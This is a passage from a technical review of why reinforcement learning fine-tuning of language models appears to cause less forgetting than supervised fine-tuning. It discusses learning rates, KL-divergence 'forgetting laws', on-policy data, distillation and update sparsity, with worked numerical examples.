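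Low learning rates account for much of RL's update sparsity, but they don't seem to fully explain why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL, so the ranges largely overlapped. Within SFT, learning rate matters a great deal. The study of image encoders also reports that when researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL to classify small images, high rates improved accuracy on the new task but caused catastrophic forgetting elsewhere. GRPO caused little forgetting at any of the settings they tried. Developers could avoid some of the damage from SFT by choosing the learning rate carefully, but RL seems to require less care.

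There is less evidence on the effect of model size. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry experiment, using only SFT, on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off each time. They say the behaviour of the largest models is unknown. Thede and colleagues tested models with up to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent effect of size, but they also did not run RL on the larger models.

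The single-task experiments were also short by the standards of RL at large AI companies. Chen and colleagues made two passes through 10,000 to 13,000 examples. Luo and colleagues trained their smaller models for 2,700 RL steps over the five tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for more than 8,000. Longer training may partly explain why Luo and colleagues saw more forgetting, but their experiments can't separate its effect from that of the number or novelty of the tasks.

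## Why solutions close to the starting model matter: KL divergence and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for one measurement that would predict how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. They tried changes in the weights, in the network's internal activity and in its outputs. The best predictor was forward KL, KL(starting || trained), averaged over prompts from the new task. They argue that a new task usually has many solutions, and that RL forgets little because it tends to find one close to the starting model by this measure. The link between KL and forgetting has good support in small experiments. The claim that RL finds the closest solution has weaker support, and there is a serious argument against measuring KL on the new task.

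### The forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues call the relationship an "empirical forgetting law". Testing it takes hundreds of training runs, which would cost too much with language models, so they built a toy task, ParityMNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small network sees a digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity (even or odd). For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many language tasks also have more than one right answer.

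The network first learned from 500 digit images and 500 clothing images from FashionMNIST. The researchers then trained it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. In RL, any answer with the correct parity earned the reward. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. Each method produced about 500 models to compare, using 15 learning rates and checkpoints saved during training.

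RL forgot less than SFT at the same accuracy, as it does in language models. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digits, RL and both kinds of SFT lay on a single curve. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve fitted to each measurement accounts for.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(starting \|\| trained) | 0.96 |
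| Reverse KL, KL(trained \|\| starting) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activity, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Weight sparsity did not predict forgetting either. A model's behavior on the new task seems to predict forgetting much better than how far its weights moved.

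In language models the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors average zero. But errors around a least-squares curve normally average zero whatever causes them, so a zero average doesn't rule out other influences on forgetting.

Chen and colleagues tested the law on two small language models and found weaker support for it, with a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across all their tasks and methods. RL always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but among the SFT runs, the ranking by KL often didn't match the ranking by forgetting. In the general-knowledge runs described earlier, Llama 3.2 1B forgot more after SFT on its own correct answers than after SFT on a larger model's, even though its KL was lower (39.3 against 48.4).

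The same model had a KL of 70.6 after RL on Countdown puzzles and showed no forgetting. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer and so depends on the task, which makes this result weaker evidence against the law than it seems. The law is best used to compare runs that share a starting model and a new task. Even then, in this data, it separates RL from SFT better than it separates different kinds of SFT.

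### SFT that forgets less than RL

If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model and not on the training method, then SFT with the right labels should cause as little forgetting as RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the digits with what they call an oracle. For each image, they took the starting network's own probabilities, removed the labels of the wrong parity, scaled up the rest to add to 1, and drew the SFT labels from that distribution.

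The starting network had learned from random labels of the right parity, so its oracle labels for a picture of a 4 would include many 0s, 2s, 6s and 8s. Training on them corrects the network's mistakes without teaching it to prefer one even number to another, whereas the ordinary SFT labels teach it that the answer for a 4 is always 0.

SFT on the oracle labels kept more accuracy on clothing than RL did at the same accuracy on digits, the best trade-off of any method the researchers tried. When they ran SFT on labels from a network that RL had already trained, it matched RL's trade-off. These experiments are better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the target themselves and forgetting changed with it.

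Rejection sampling is the nearest thing to an oracle for a language model. Chen and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.2 1B on its own correct answers, but the run ended up far from its target, with a KL of 39.3 compared with 4.1 for RL on the same task. They sampled only five answers per question and trained on the correct ones twice, at a fairly high learning rate. That could easily teach a model to repeat those particular answers, whereas the oracle would preserve its whole range of correct ones.

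### Four possible answers

A small example shows what it means for one solution to be closer than another. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the starting model gives them these probabilities:

| Answer | Correct? | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.3 |
| B | yes | 0.1 |
| C | no | 0.4 |
| D | no | 0.2 |

The model is right 40 per cent of the time. If a developer samples its answers and keeps only the correct ones, A makes up 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent of what is left, and B makes up 25 per cent. A model that learned exactly this distribution would always be right. Its reverse KL from the starting model would be

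0.75 × ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1) = ln(2.5) ≈ 0.92 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural. Both fractions come to 2.5 because filtering multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same amount, 1/0.4.

Suppose the developer instead fine-tunes the model on a teacher that always answers B. The resulting model is also right every time, but its reverse KL is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. It now always gives an answer it used to give one time in ten, and has dropped the other correct answer, which it used to prefer.

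The first figure is the lowest that any perfect solution can reach. Let p be the starting model's success rate, let q\* be its distribution after filtering, and let q be any distribution that contains only correct answers. For every correct answer, the starting probability is p times its probability under q\*. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL(q || starting) = KL(q || q\*) + ln(1/p).

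Dymetman (2026) sets out this derivation in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The first term is zero only when q equals q\*, so a perfectly accurate model has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) from the starting model, and only q\* reaches that minimum. For the model that always answers B, the first term is ln(1/0.25), or 1.386, and adding 0.916 gives the 2.30 nats.

The minimum KL divergence depends only on how often the starting model was right. It is about 0.1 nats for a success rate of 90 per cent and 4.6 nats for 1 per cent, so even the closest solution to a hard problem can be far from the starting model.

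Dymetman also gives the minimum for a less than perfect accuracy m:

m × ln(m/p) + (1 − m) × ln((1 − m)/(1 − p)).

Going from 40 to 90 per cent costs at least 0.55 nats in the example. The last ten points cost another 0.37.

### Does RL find the closest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, policy gradient methods such as GRPO converge to a policy that always answers correctly. Of all such policies, they reach the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting model, even without a KL penalty.

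The proof treats RL as a cycle of two steps. The first keeps only the correct answers from the current policy, and the second fits the policy as closely as possible to those answers. In the four-answer example, one cycle would take the model to 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B, and further cycles would not change these percentages.

The reward doesn't favour the solution closest to the starting model. As Dymetman points out, a model that always answers B earns the same perfect score as one that splits its answers 75 to 25. So if RL ends up at the closest solution, the reason must be the path training takes, and the theorem's assumptions about that path matter a good deal.

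This argument requires a reward that marks each answer as right or wrong. If the reward is instead 0.9 for A and 1 for B, the only optimal policy is to answer B every time, so there is no closer optimum for RL to reach. That policy has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the starting model. RLHF uses graded rewards like these.

The main text also assumes that the policies the model can represent form a convex set, while the detailed proof assumes that they form an exponential family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy these assumptions, and say this may prevent exact convergence.

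Dymetman built a tiny model in which the problem is severe. It generates three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is correct if the first and last symbols match. But the model picks the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered distribution. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, but when the KL penalty was weak compared with the reward, the trained model gave more than 99 per cent of its probability to just one of them, 0-0-0.

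A more capable version, which could represent the filtered distribution, also collapsed when the penalty was weak. Starting from a model trained with a moderate penalty made the collapse much less severe. So gradient training can fail to find the closest solution even when the model can represent it.

The argument also assumes that training reaches a perfect policy. The detailed proof requires every policy in the family to give every answer some probability, and one of those policies to be right every time. These can't both be true if any answer is wrong. Training can approach perfect accuracy as a limit, but most real runs stop far short of it.

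The most important gap is between the two-step cycle and what RL does. The proof requires each round to fit the filtered answers almost completely, but a real RL update takes only one small step in that direction before sampling again. This difference changes which solution training reaches.

Give each of the four answers its own adjustable score, with probabilities that depend on the scores in the usual way. The average push on a score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward:

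- A: 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.18
- B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.06

A and B are equally correct, but the model samples A three times as often, so A's score rises three times as fast. The model then samples A even more often, which widens the gap further. If the steps are very small and follow the average update, the model gives A a probability of 97.3 per cent and B 1.7 per cent by the time it reaches 99 per cent accuracy. With unlimited training it would always answer A.

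*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same result in an experiment with GRPO. The policy chose from a short list of outputs, three of them correct, and the probability eventually concentrated on the correct output that had been the most likely of the three at the start.

Always answering A has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, compared with 0.92 for the closest solution and 2.30 for always answering B. In this example, RL tends toward the correct answer that was most probable under the starting model. This usually keeps the trained model fairly close to the starting model, but it is a weaker property than the theorem's.

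It also means SFT has no built-in disadvantage. A teacher that always answers A would lead SFT to the same solution as RL, and one that mixes the answers 75 to 25 would lead it to a solution closer to the starting model, much as the oracle did with the digits. SFT ends up far from the starting model when the teacher tends to answer differently from the model, which is common when the teacher is a person or another model.

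### The theorem and the law use different KLs

The theorem concerns reverse KL, but the forgetting law uses forward KL, which is infinite for every perfect policy in the example. The forward KL sum includes the term 0.4 × ln(0.4/0) for answer C, which is infinite whether the model answers A, B or a mixture. So at perfect accuracy, the law can't be used to distinguish close solutions from distant ones.

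A language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so this table compares slightly imperfect policies, with about 99 per cent accuracy. The even-handed policy puts the remaining 1 per cent on C and D in their original proportions. The policy that imitates the B teacher gives B 99 per cent and divides the rest among A, C and D in proportion to their starting probabilities. Because A is also correct, this policy is right slightly more than 99 per cent of the time.

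| Policy after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in their original 3-to-1 ratio | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| RL in very small steps (nearly always A) | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| Imitates a teacher that always answers B | 2.22 | 3.82 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, so in this case a solution that is close to the starting model by the theorem's measure is also close by the law's measure.

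That depends on the policies being about equally accurate. Most of the forward KL in the table comes from the probability the model took from C and D, its old mistakes. If the even-handed policy improves from 99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy, its forward KL rises from 2.09 to 4.85, while its reverse KL rises only from 0.86 to 0.92. By forward KL, it is then further from the starting model than the policy that switched to B.

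Taken literally, the law would then predict that correcting the last few mistakes causes more forgetting than replacing the model's preferred answer. It's hard to see why that would be true in general. In the digit experiments, reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL (0.93 against 0.96), so the evidence for choosing one direction over the other isn't strong.

The oracle's formal definition has the same problem. Shenfeld and colleagues define it as the perfect labelling with the lowest forward KL, but forward KL is infinite for every perfect labelling if the starting network gives the wrong labels any probability. If the labelling may contain a small fixed share of errors, minimising KL in either direction favours keeping the correct labels in their original proportions. The experiment's target was therefore sensible, even though its formula doesn't quite work.

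### A model with two peaks

Chen and colleagues start instead from a puzzle about KL divergence, whose properties seem to predict the opposite of what happens.

They use "forward" and "reverse" KL for a different pair of policies, the trained one and an ideal one that does well on both old and new tasks. SFT minimizes KL(ideal || trained), which is large when the trained policy leaves out something the ideal one does. RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(trained || ideal), which penalizes such omissions less. On the usual reading, SFT should therefore preserve old abilities and RL should lose them.

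To see why this fails, they replaced the language model with bell curves on a line. The ideal policy has an old-task peak at −3, with 75 per cent of the probability, and a new-task peak at 3.5, with the other 25 per cent. They trained a simpler policy until its overlap with the new peak, measured from 0 to 1, rose by 0.9, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it lost.

The usual reading was right when the policy was a single bell curve. The curve began over the old peak and had to leave it to reach the new one. The stand-in for SFT stretched the curve across both peaks, while the stand-in for RL moved it over more completely, so the SFT version lost less of its old overlap (0.64, compared with 0.70 for RL).

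The result reversed when the policy had two peaks, one near the old task at −3.5 and a spare one at 0.5. RL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the other mostly unchanged. SFT also moved probability away from the old peak to cover the new one, and lost 0.12. Lowering SFT's learning rate didn't help, because the policy then failed to reach the new task.

Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the two-peaked policy because they can already do many things. By their argument, RL forgets little when it can adapt an existing behaviour that is close to the new task and unrelated to the old ones. The spare peak started 3 units from its target, and when they increased this distance to between 4 and 6 units, RL showed the forgetting described earlier.

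The simulation usefully illustrates how RL could forget less, but it leaves out most of what happens in a real network. It puts the old and new tasks on the same line, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability left for the other. A language model gets different prompts for different tasks, so it can put all its probability on good answers in each case. It forgets because the tasks share weights, and the simulation has no such weights.

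The comparison may also be biased towards RL. SFT's samples came only from the new peak, while the target described in the appendix also includes the old peak, so the RL stand-in seems to have been directly rewarded for keeping it. A reward for solving Countdown puzzles does not directly encourage a model to stay good at conversation.

### Measuring KL on the old tasks

Luo and colleagues object to the forgetting law more directly. Forgetting is a change in what a model does on its old tasks, so they argue that KL on those tasks is what limits it. They prove a bound:

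change in old-task score ≤ B × √(H × D / 2).

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL(old || current) per token. "Old" means the model before the new training. The average is over old-task prompts and the old model's answers to them.

The proof has three steps. If the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers differ by at most δ, their average rewards differ by at most B × δ. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits δ to at most √(KL/2). The KL for a whole answer is the sum of the KLs for its tokens, which is H × D.

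If the reward is 0 or 1 and the KL for a whole answer is 0.02 nats, the score on the old task can fall by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so any drop is possible. A 1,000-token answer reaches 2 nats when the KL averages just 0.002 nats per token, so the guarantee is useful only when the model has hardly changed on the old task. A large KL doesn't imply forgetting either, because a model might word its answers quite differently and still get them right.

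No similar guarantee exists for KL on the new task. For example, a weight might have little influence on the new task (Fisher information 0.01) but a lot on an old one (Fisher information 1). If training changes that weight by 0.2, the approximation used earlier (half the Fisher information times the square of the change) gives a KL of 0.0002 on the new task and 0.02 on the old one, 100 times as much. Measuring KL only on the new task would miss the larger KL on the old one.

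New-task KL is therefore a good proxy when the old and new tasks depend on the weights in similar ways, and can mislead when they don't. Shenfeld and colleagues' toy setting is a favourable case, with one small network and two sets of small greyscale images. All the output measurements they compared used the digits, which were the new task. They didn't report how well KL on the clothing images predicted forgetting, so their results don't show that KL is better measured on the new task. They measured it there because nobody can list everything a language model could do before training.

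Luo and colleagues also offer experimental evidence, which is less clear than they suggest. They trained some models with GRPO's usual KL penalty, which applies to prompts from the current task, and report that it failed to reduce forgetting and made the models learn less. These are their averages over the five new tasks, in per cent:

| Model and method | Just after training on each task | At the end | Fall |
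|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, no penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B, with penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 4B, no penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B, with penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |

The penalty cut the fall by roughly 40 per cent in both models. In the smaller model, this may be mostly because it had less to forget, and its final score was lower than without the penalty. But the 4B model learned almost as much with the penalty as without it, and its final score was nearly 4 points higher. Staying close to the starting model on the current task seems to have helped the 4B model keep earlier skills, though it didn't prevent forgetting.

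*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that KL on old data is what matters for forgetting, because the researchers controlled it directly. During SFT on new material, they added a penalty on KL(starting || trained), measured on text like the model's original training data. Where they lacked such text, they used text the model generated when given only the marker that opens a document.

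In one experiment, they taught Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on three tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. The penalty prevented almost all of that drop, and it worked as well with text the model had written itself as with text from another model's training data.

They also taught Spanish to small models that had learned English, and stopped each run at the same level of performance in Spanish. Runs with a stronger penalty on English text forgot less English. Since all the runs had learned Spanish equally well, their predictions on Spanish text had probably changed by similar amounts. If so, KL on the new task would explain little of the difference in how much English they forgot.

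A model could learn Spanish without getting worse at English only if it had capacity to spare. A model with 6 million parameters could do this after training on 20 tokens per parameter, but after 17,000 tokens per parameter, a model of the same size could learn Spanish only by losing some English, however strong the penalty was. None of these experiments used RL, and most used models far smaller than those used in practice. But they suggest that when pretraining has already filled a network's capacity, there may be no solution that preserves everything the model knew, in which case no training method could avoid forgetting.

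## Is on-policy data the cause?

Both groups that found much less forgetting with RL on a single new task attribute it to on-policy data. But RL usually differs from SFT in several ways at once, and any of them could affect forgetting:

| | SFT | RL with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the responses | People or another model | The model in training |
| Use of wrong answers | None | Training makes them less likely |
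| KL penalty | Rare | Common |
| Feedback | A target for every token | One score per response |
| Learning rate | Usually higher | Usually lower |

Experiments have largely ruled out the KL penalty and the use of wrong answers as causes of low forgetting. There is good evidence that a model forgets less when it learns from answers like its own. But on-policy text doesn't reduce forgetting when a teacher model sets the target for each token. The learning rate also has a large, separate effect on forgetting.

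### Negative examples and the KL penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with four methods, to separate the effect of on-policy data from that of negative examples (wrong answers that training makes less likely):

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

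1–0 Reinforce samples answers as GRPO does, but learns only from the correct ones. SimPO is a preference method that makes the correct answer in each pair more likely relative to the wrong one. 1–0 Reinforce had about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO's was similar to SFT's. At the same accuracy, the two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also stayed much closer to the starting model in KL divergence than SFT and SimPO did.

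The match between 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO is less surprising than it looks. Take the earlier model that picks the correct method A with probability 0.375 and the wrong method B otherwise. If only correct answers count, the average push on the log-odds of A is

0.375 × 1 × 0.625 ≈ 0.234.

If training first subtracts the mean reward of 0.375, so that wrong answers count against B, the average push is

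0.375 × 0.625 × 0.625 + 0.625 × (−0.375) × (−0.375) ≈ 0.234.

The two are equal because probabilities add up to 1, so making A more likely already makes B less likely. When a model learns from its own samples, negative examples mainly make the updates less noisy.

SimPO's result is more informative, but its wrong answers came from another model, so it doesn't show what would happen if an offline method used the model's own mistakes. The on-policy runs also sampled 64 answers to each question, while SFT used a single fixed one. Some of SFT's forgetting may therefore come from training on only one answer per question.

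The KL penalty is easier to rule out, since Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without a penalty and found similar trade-offs, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A penalty can still help, as it seemed to when Luo and colleagues trained on five tasks in sequence, but even without one, RL can forget less than SFT.

### Regularization from the reward

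In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai and colleagues agree that the KL penalty is not the main reason for RL's low forgetting, and they also rule out the reasoning that RL models write before answering. They instead credit "implicit regularization", RL's tendency to make conservative updates without an explicit penalty.

Other researchers describe this claim in different ways. Shenfeld and colleagues take it to be about negative examples, and Chen and colleagues about how GRPO calculates advantages. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, describe it as an effect of updates guided by rewards. Their reading may be the closest, since their paper shares five authors with the one that made the claim.

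The earlier limit on RL gradients suggests how rewards could have this effect. The limit is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward, which is 0.484 when the model is right three times in eight but only about 0.1 when it is right 99 per cent of the time. RL therefore makes smaller updates on questions the model has mastered, while SFT keeps making its fixed examples more likely. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation, but a group of answers that are all correct still produces no update, which happens in about 92 per cent of groups of eight at 99 per cent accuracy.

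Chen and colleagues tested the role of the advantage by replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older RL method that uses the raw reward. Because wrong answers received a reward of 0, REINFORCE also ignored them. After training on general knowledge or number puzzles, the models' scores on other tasks did not fall. But the models often learned much less with REINFORCE than with GRPO. On the puzzles, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

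The results for instruction following fit the conclusion less well. Llama gained about as much with REINFORCE (17.8 points) as with GRPO (18.4), but its scores on other tasks fell by 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. SFT produced a somewhat larger gain but a far larger drop. So the advantage calculation may help preserve some abilities, but it can't explain most of the difference between RL and SFT.

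### Learning from the model's own answers

The best evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting comes from experiments that keep the SFT objective and change only the answers. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on either instruction following or general knowledge, using answers from a larger model, the starting model, or the current model at the beginning of each pass through the data. The first two kinds of answers caused severe forgetting. With fresh answers for each pass, the models forgot little or nothing, and their accuracy was similar to or higher than with the larger model's answers.

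This version of SFT used no KL penalty or negative examples and didn't need new answers at every step. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also came close to RL, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting.

Fresh answers may also help just by giving the model less chance to memorize particular wordings. Sampling new answers from the unchanged starting model before each pass would show how much of the benefit comes from variety and how much from using answers from the current model.

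Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, found that training on answers from earlier versions of a model can help even without a reward. They saved ten checkpoints during an ordinary SFT run and had each one answer the training questions, with no program checking whether the answers were right. They then trained a new copy of the starting model on a mixture of these answers and the original examples, giving the originals a quarter of the weight.

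In mathematics, the new model scored 62.8 per cent, close to the 62.4 for ordinary SFT and 63.5 for GRPO. Khan and colleagues report that the model forgot much less than those trained with ordinary or iterative SFT, though more than those trained with RL. This suggests that some of RL's advantage comes from the answers it trains on rather than from scoring them.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why training on another writer's answers does damage even when they are all correct. It analyses a simple model that picks one label from several, where more than one can be right. SFT teaches the model to prefer the labels that the examples happen to use. Because the same weights also separate right labels from wrong ones, learning this preference can cause errors on earlier tasks. RL rewards all the correct labels equally, which keeps them equally likely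 if they start that way and training follows the exact average gradient. A language model's correct answers are seldom equally likely at the start, and RL tends to favour the one that was already most likely.

### Changing the writer but not the teacher

Piskorz and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters which model generates the training text. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on medical reasoning, science and number puzzles, with 8-billion-parameter Llama models as teachers. Either the student or the teacher generated the text, but the teacher always supplied the target probabilities.

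They also varied the learning rate and the direction of KL divergence. The KL here compares teacher and student, so forward KL is KL(teacher || student) and reverse KL is KL(student || teacher). Each combination ran for 150 steps with three random seeds. These are the ranges across both writers and both directions:

| | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on seven other tests | Changed by at most 1.3 points | Fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points |
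| Weights unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 85.3% to 89.6% | 51.9% to 60.0% |

The learning rate affected both forgetting and sparsity far more than who wrote the training text did. The lower rate also didn't reduce performance on the new tasks. With forward KL, average accuracy on them was between 71 and 73 per cent for every combination of writer and learning rate.

In a finer comparison of learning rates on the puzzles, training on teacher-written text usually caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own text. Piskorz and colleagues also blended the teacher's and student's probabilities to generate text that resembled the student's to varying degrees. At the higher learning rate, with one Qwen run per setting, text closer to the student's generally led to more forgetting.

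Most of these tasks had short answers, averaging 94 to 135 tokens. On-policy data might matter more in long answers, where small differences between the models add up. Piskorz and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on mathematics problems whose teacher answers averaged 622 tokens, training for 1,000 steps. The higher learning rate again caused most of the forgetting. On-policy text with reverse KL gave the best mathematics score at the lower rate, but the researchers ran each combination only once.

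### How far distillation carries over to RL

These results are strong evidence that a model can forget even when it trains on its own text. They are weaker evidence about RL, in which the model's own probabilities also shape what it learns. RL raises or lowers the probability of answers the model already gives. In on-policy distillation, the model generates the text, but the teacher supplies the target for each token.

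In the earlier example with four possible answers, the starting model gave the correct answers A and B probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose each answer is a single token and the teacher always answers B. On-policy and off-policy distillation are the same computation in this case, because both compare the teacher and student immediately after the question. Either way, the student learns to answer B and ends up 2.30 nats from the starting model in reverse KL. RL in small steps would move towards always answering A, which is 1.20 nats from the starting model.

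Piskorz and colleagues tested whether it matters who writes the text on which the student gets feedback. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, using fresh answers also changed the target, since the model learned to imitate answers it could already give. The two results can both be right if forgetting depends more on how close the target is to the model than on who wrote the text.

The teacher also gives much more feedback, with a probability for every possible token at each position, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer. This may be why the students learned so well in 150 steps at a low learning rate, unlike the model that Chen and colleagues trained on its own correct answers.

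The teachers came from the same model family as the students, which may also have made their text unusually easy to learn from. Training on text from a less similar teacher or a human writer could change the student's behaviour more. None of the students had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

On-policy text did have benefits that the forgetting scores didn't measure. Students that had trained on their own text did better on harder puzzles with four numbers instead of three, although this advantage didn't reliably last through later RL. In another experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English, while almost all the others, including those trained on their own text with forward KL, switched to Spanish. When the student had begun in English, the teacher probably still gave English continuations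 a fair probability, and reverse KL allowed the student to concentrate on those.

### On-policy training that forgets more

In self-distillation, a model is its own teacher. The teacher copy sees extra information, such as a correct solution, and scores each token of an answer that the student copy wrote without that information. Wang and colleagues compared SDPO, a self-distillation method, with GRPO. Both methods use on-policy data, but SDPO gives feedback on every token.

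A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. SDPO with a fixed teacher learned faster at first. After the mathematics stage, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, had risen from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent, while GRPO reached 44.7 per cent. But by the end of the sequence, SDPO's AIME score had fallen to 34.4 per cent, and its tool-use score was 9.9 per cent, down from 48.9 per cent before any training. The GRPO model finished above its starting level in every category.

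This result suggests that on-policy data alone doesn't prevent forgetting, but the two methods also had different learning rates. Wang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for SDPO and 10⁻⁶ for GRPO, following the work that introduced SDPO, and the difference in forgetting could come largely from this tenfold gap. The SDPO model had also learned more mathematics, so it had more to forget.

Comparisons between versions of SDPO are more useful, because they share a learning rate. When the teacher moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero. The teacher could pick up odd patterns from the student's answers and then train the student to repeat them. Adding feedback on the model's written reasoning also made it start forgetting earlier in the sequence of tasks. So on-policy training can fail badly when its targets are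 unstable or reward irrelevant patterns.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect more forgetting from SDPO. Take the model that SDPO is aiming for, and call the closest policy to the starting model with the same success rate "closest". They prove that

KL(target || starting) = KL(closest || starting) + KL(target || closest).

The last term is never negative, so SDPO's target is at least as far from the starting model as it needs to be. But the equation holds for any policy, including one trained with GRPO. In the four-answer example, RL in small steps had moved the model about 0.21 nats further than necessary at 99 per cent accuracy. The theorem doesn't compare the size of the last term for the two methods, so it doesn't show that SDPO moves further than GRPO.

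### Low learning rates

There is also evidence outside distillation that lower learning rates reduce forgetting. When Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to their small English models, those trained at lower rates forgot less English, though the benefit levelled off at very low rates. All the models had learned Spanish equally well, so the lower rates didn't reduce forgetting merely by making the models learn less.

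*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason. Researchers fine-tuned models on artificial data that used only some of the rules in the original data. The change in the models' output depended on the number of steps times the learning rate, while the loss of information in their internal activity depended on the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. If this holds more generally, training at a fifth of the learning rate for five times as many steps would change the output by the same amount but lose only a fifth as much internal information.

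RL also tends to learn slowly. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* describes an experiment in which models that process images and text learned to solve jigsaw puzzles. SFT taught the task quickly but caused catastrophic forgetting, while RL took longer and preserved earlier knowledge. Such a comparison can't separate the effects of slower learning and on-policy data.

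However, a low learning rate doesn't seem to be enough to protect a model during SFT. Chen and colleagues list a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That is half the lower rate in the distillation experiments, though the rates aren't directly comparable because larger models often need lower ones. Two passes through the general-knowledge questions took about 190 steps, not many more than the 150 in distillation, yet SFT cut the model's scores on other tasks by 38.5 points.

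Using the same learning rate for RL and SFT doesn't make the comparison fair either. RL can still move the weights less, because its gradients seem to cancel out more across steps. If they cancel out more because RL's rewards are sparse and noisy, the smaller movement is partly a result of RL itself.

Whether RL's low learning rate is a confound depends on the question. For a developer choosing between ordinary RL and SFT, it counts as part of RL, since GRPO can become unstable at higher rates. But to show that on-policy data causes the difference, researchers have to control for the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues did so only in part. They tried overlapping ranges of rates for the two methods, but comparing the best runs from each range doesn't show how much each method forgot at the same rate.

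A more decisive experiment would compare RL, SFT on correct answers close to what the current model would write, and SFT on correct answers far from what it would write. It would run all three at several learning rates, with the same number of different answers per question, and compare forgetting once all the models had learned the new task equally well.

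## What happens as reinforcement learning compute grows

Most of the experiments described so far trained small models for a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AI companies now run RL for much longer and on much larger models. Longer training changes more of the stored weights, and limiting the change in each step doesn't keep a model close to its starting point after thousands of steps. But rewards provide little information, even over a very long run. Researchers still disagree about whether long RL leads a model to new solutions or mostly makes it better at finding ones it could already reach.

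### Update sparsity in long runs

Zhu and colleagues applied their exact bf16 test to five RL models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Two came from ProRL, an NVIDIA project that ran RL for more than 3,000 steps.

| Model | Training data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | 53.8% |
| Archer-Code | Programming | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | Programming | 45.5% |
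| ProRL | Mixed | 38.4% |
| ProRL v2 | Mixed | 36.3% |

ProRL changed more than 60 per cent of the weights. The length of its training may not be the only reason, because more varied data could also affect more weights. ProRL's data covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, while each of the other models trained on one subject.

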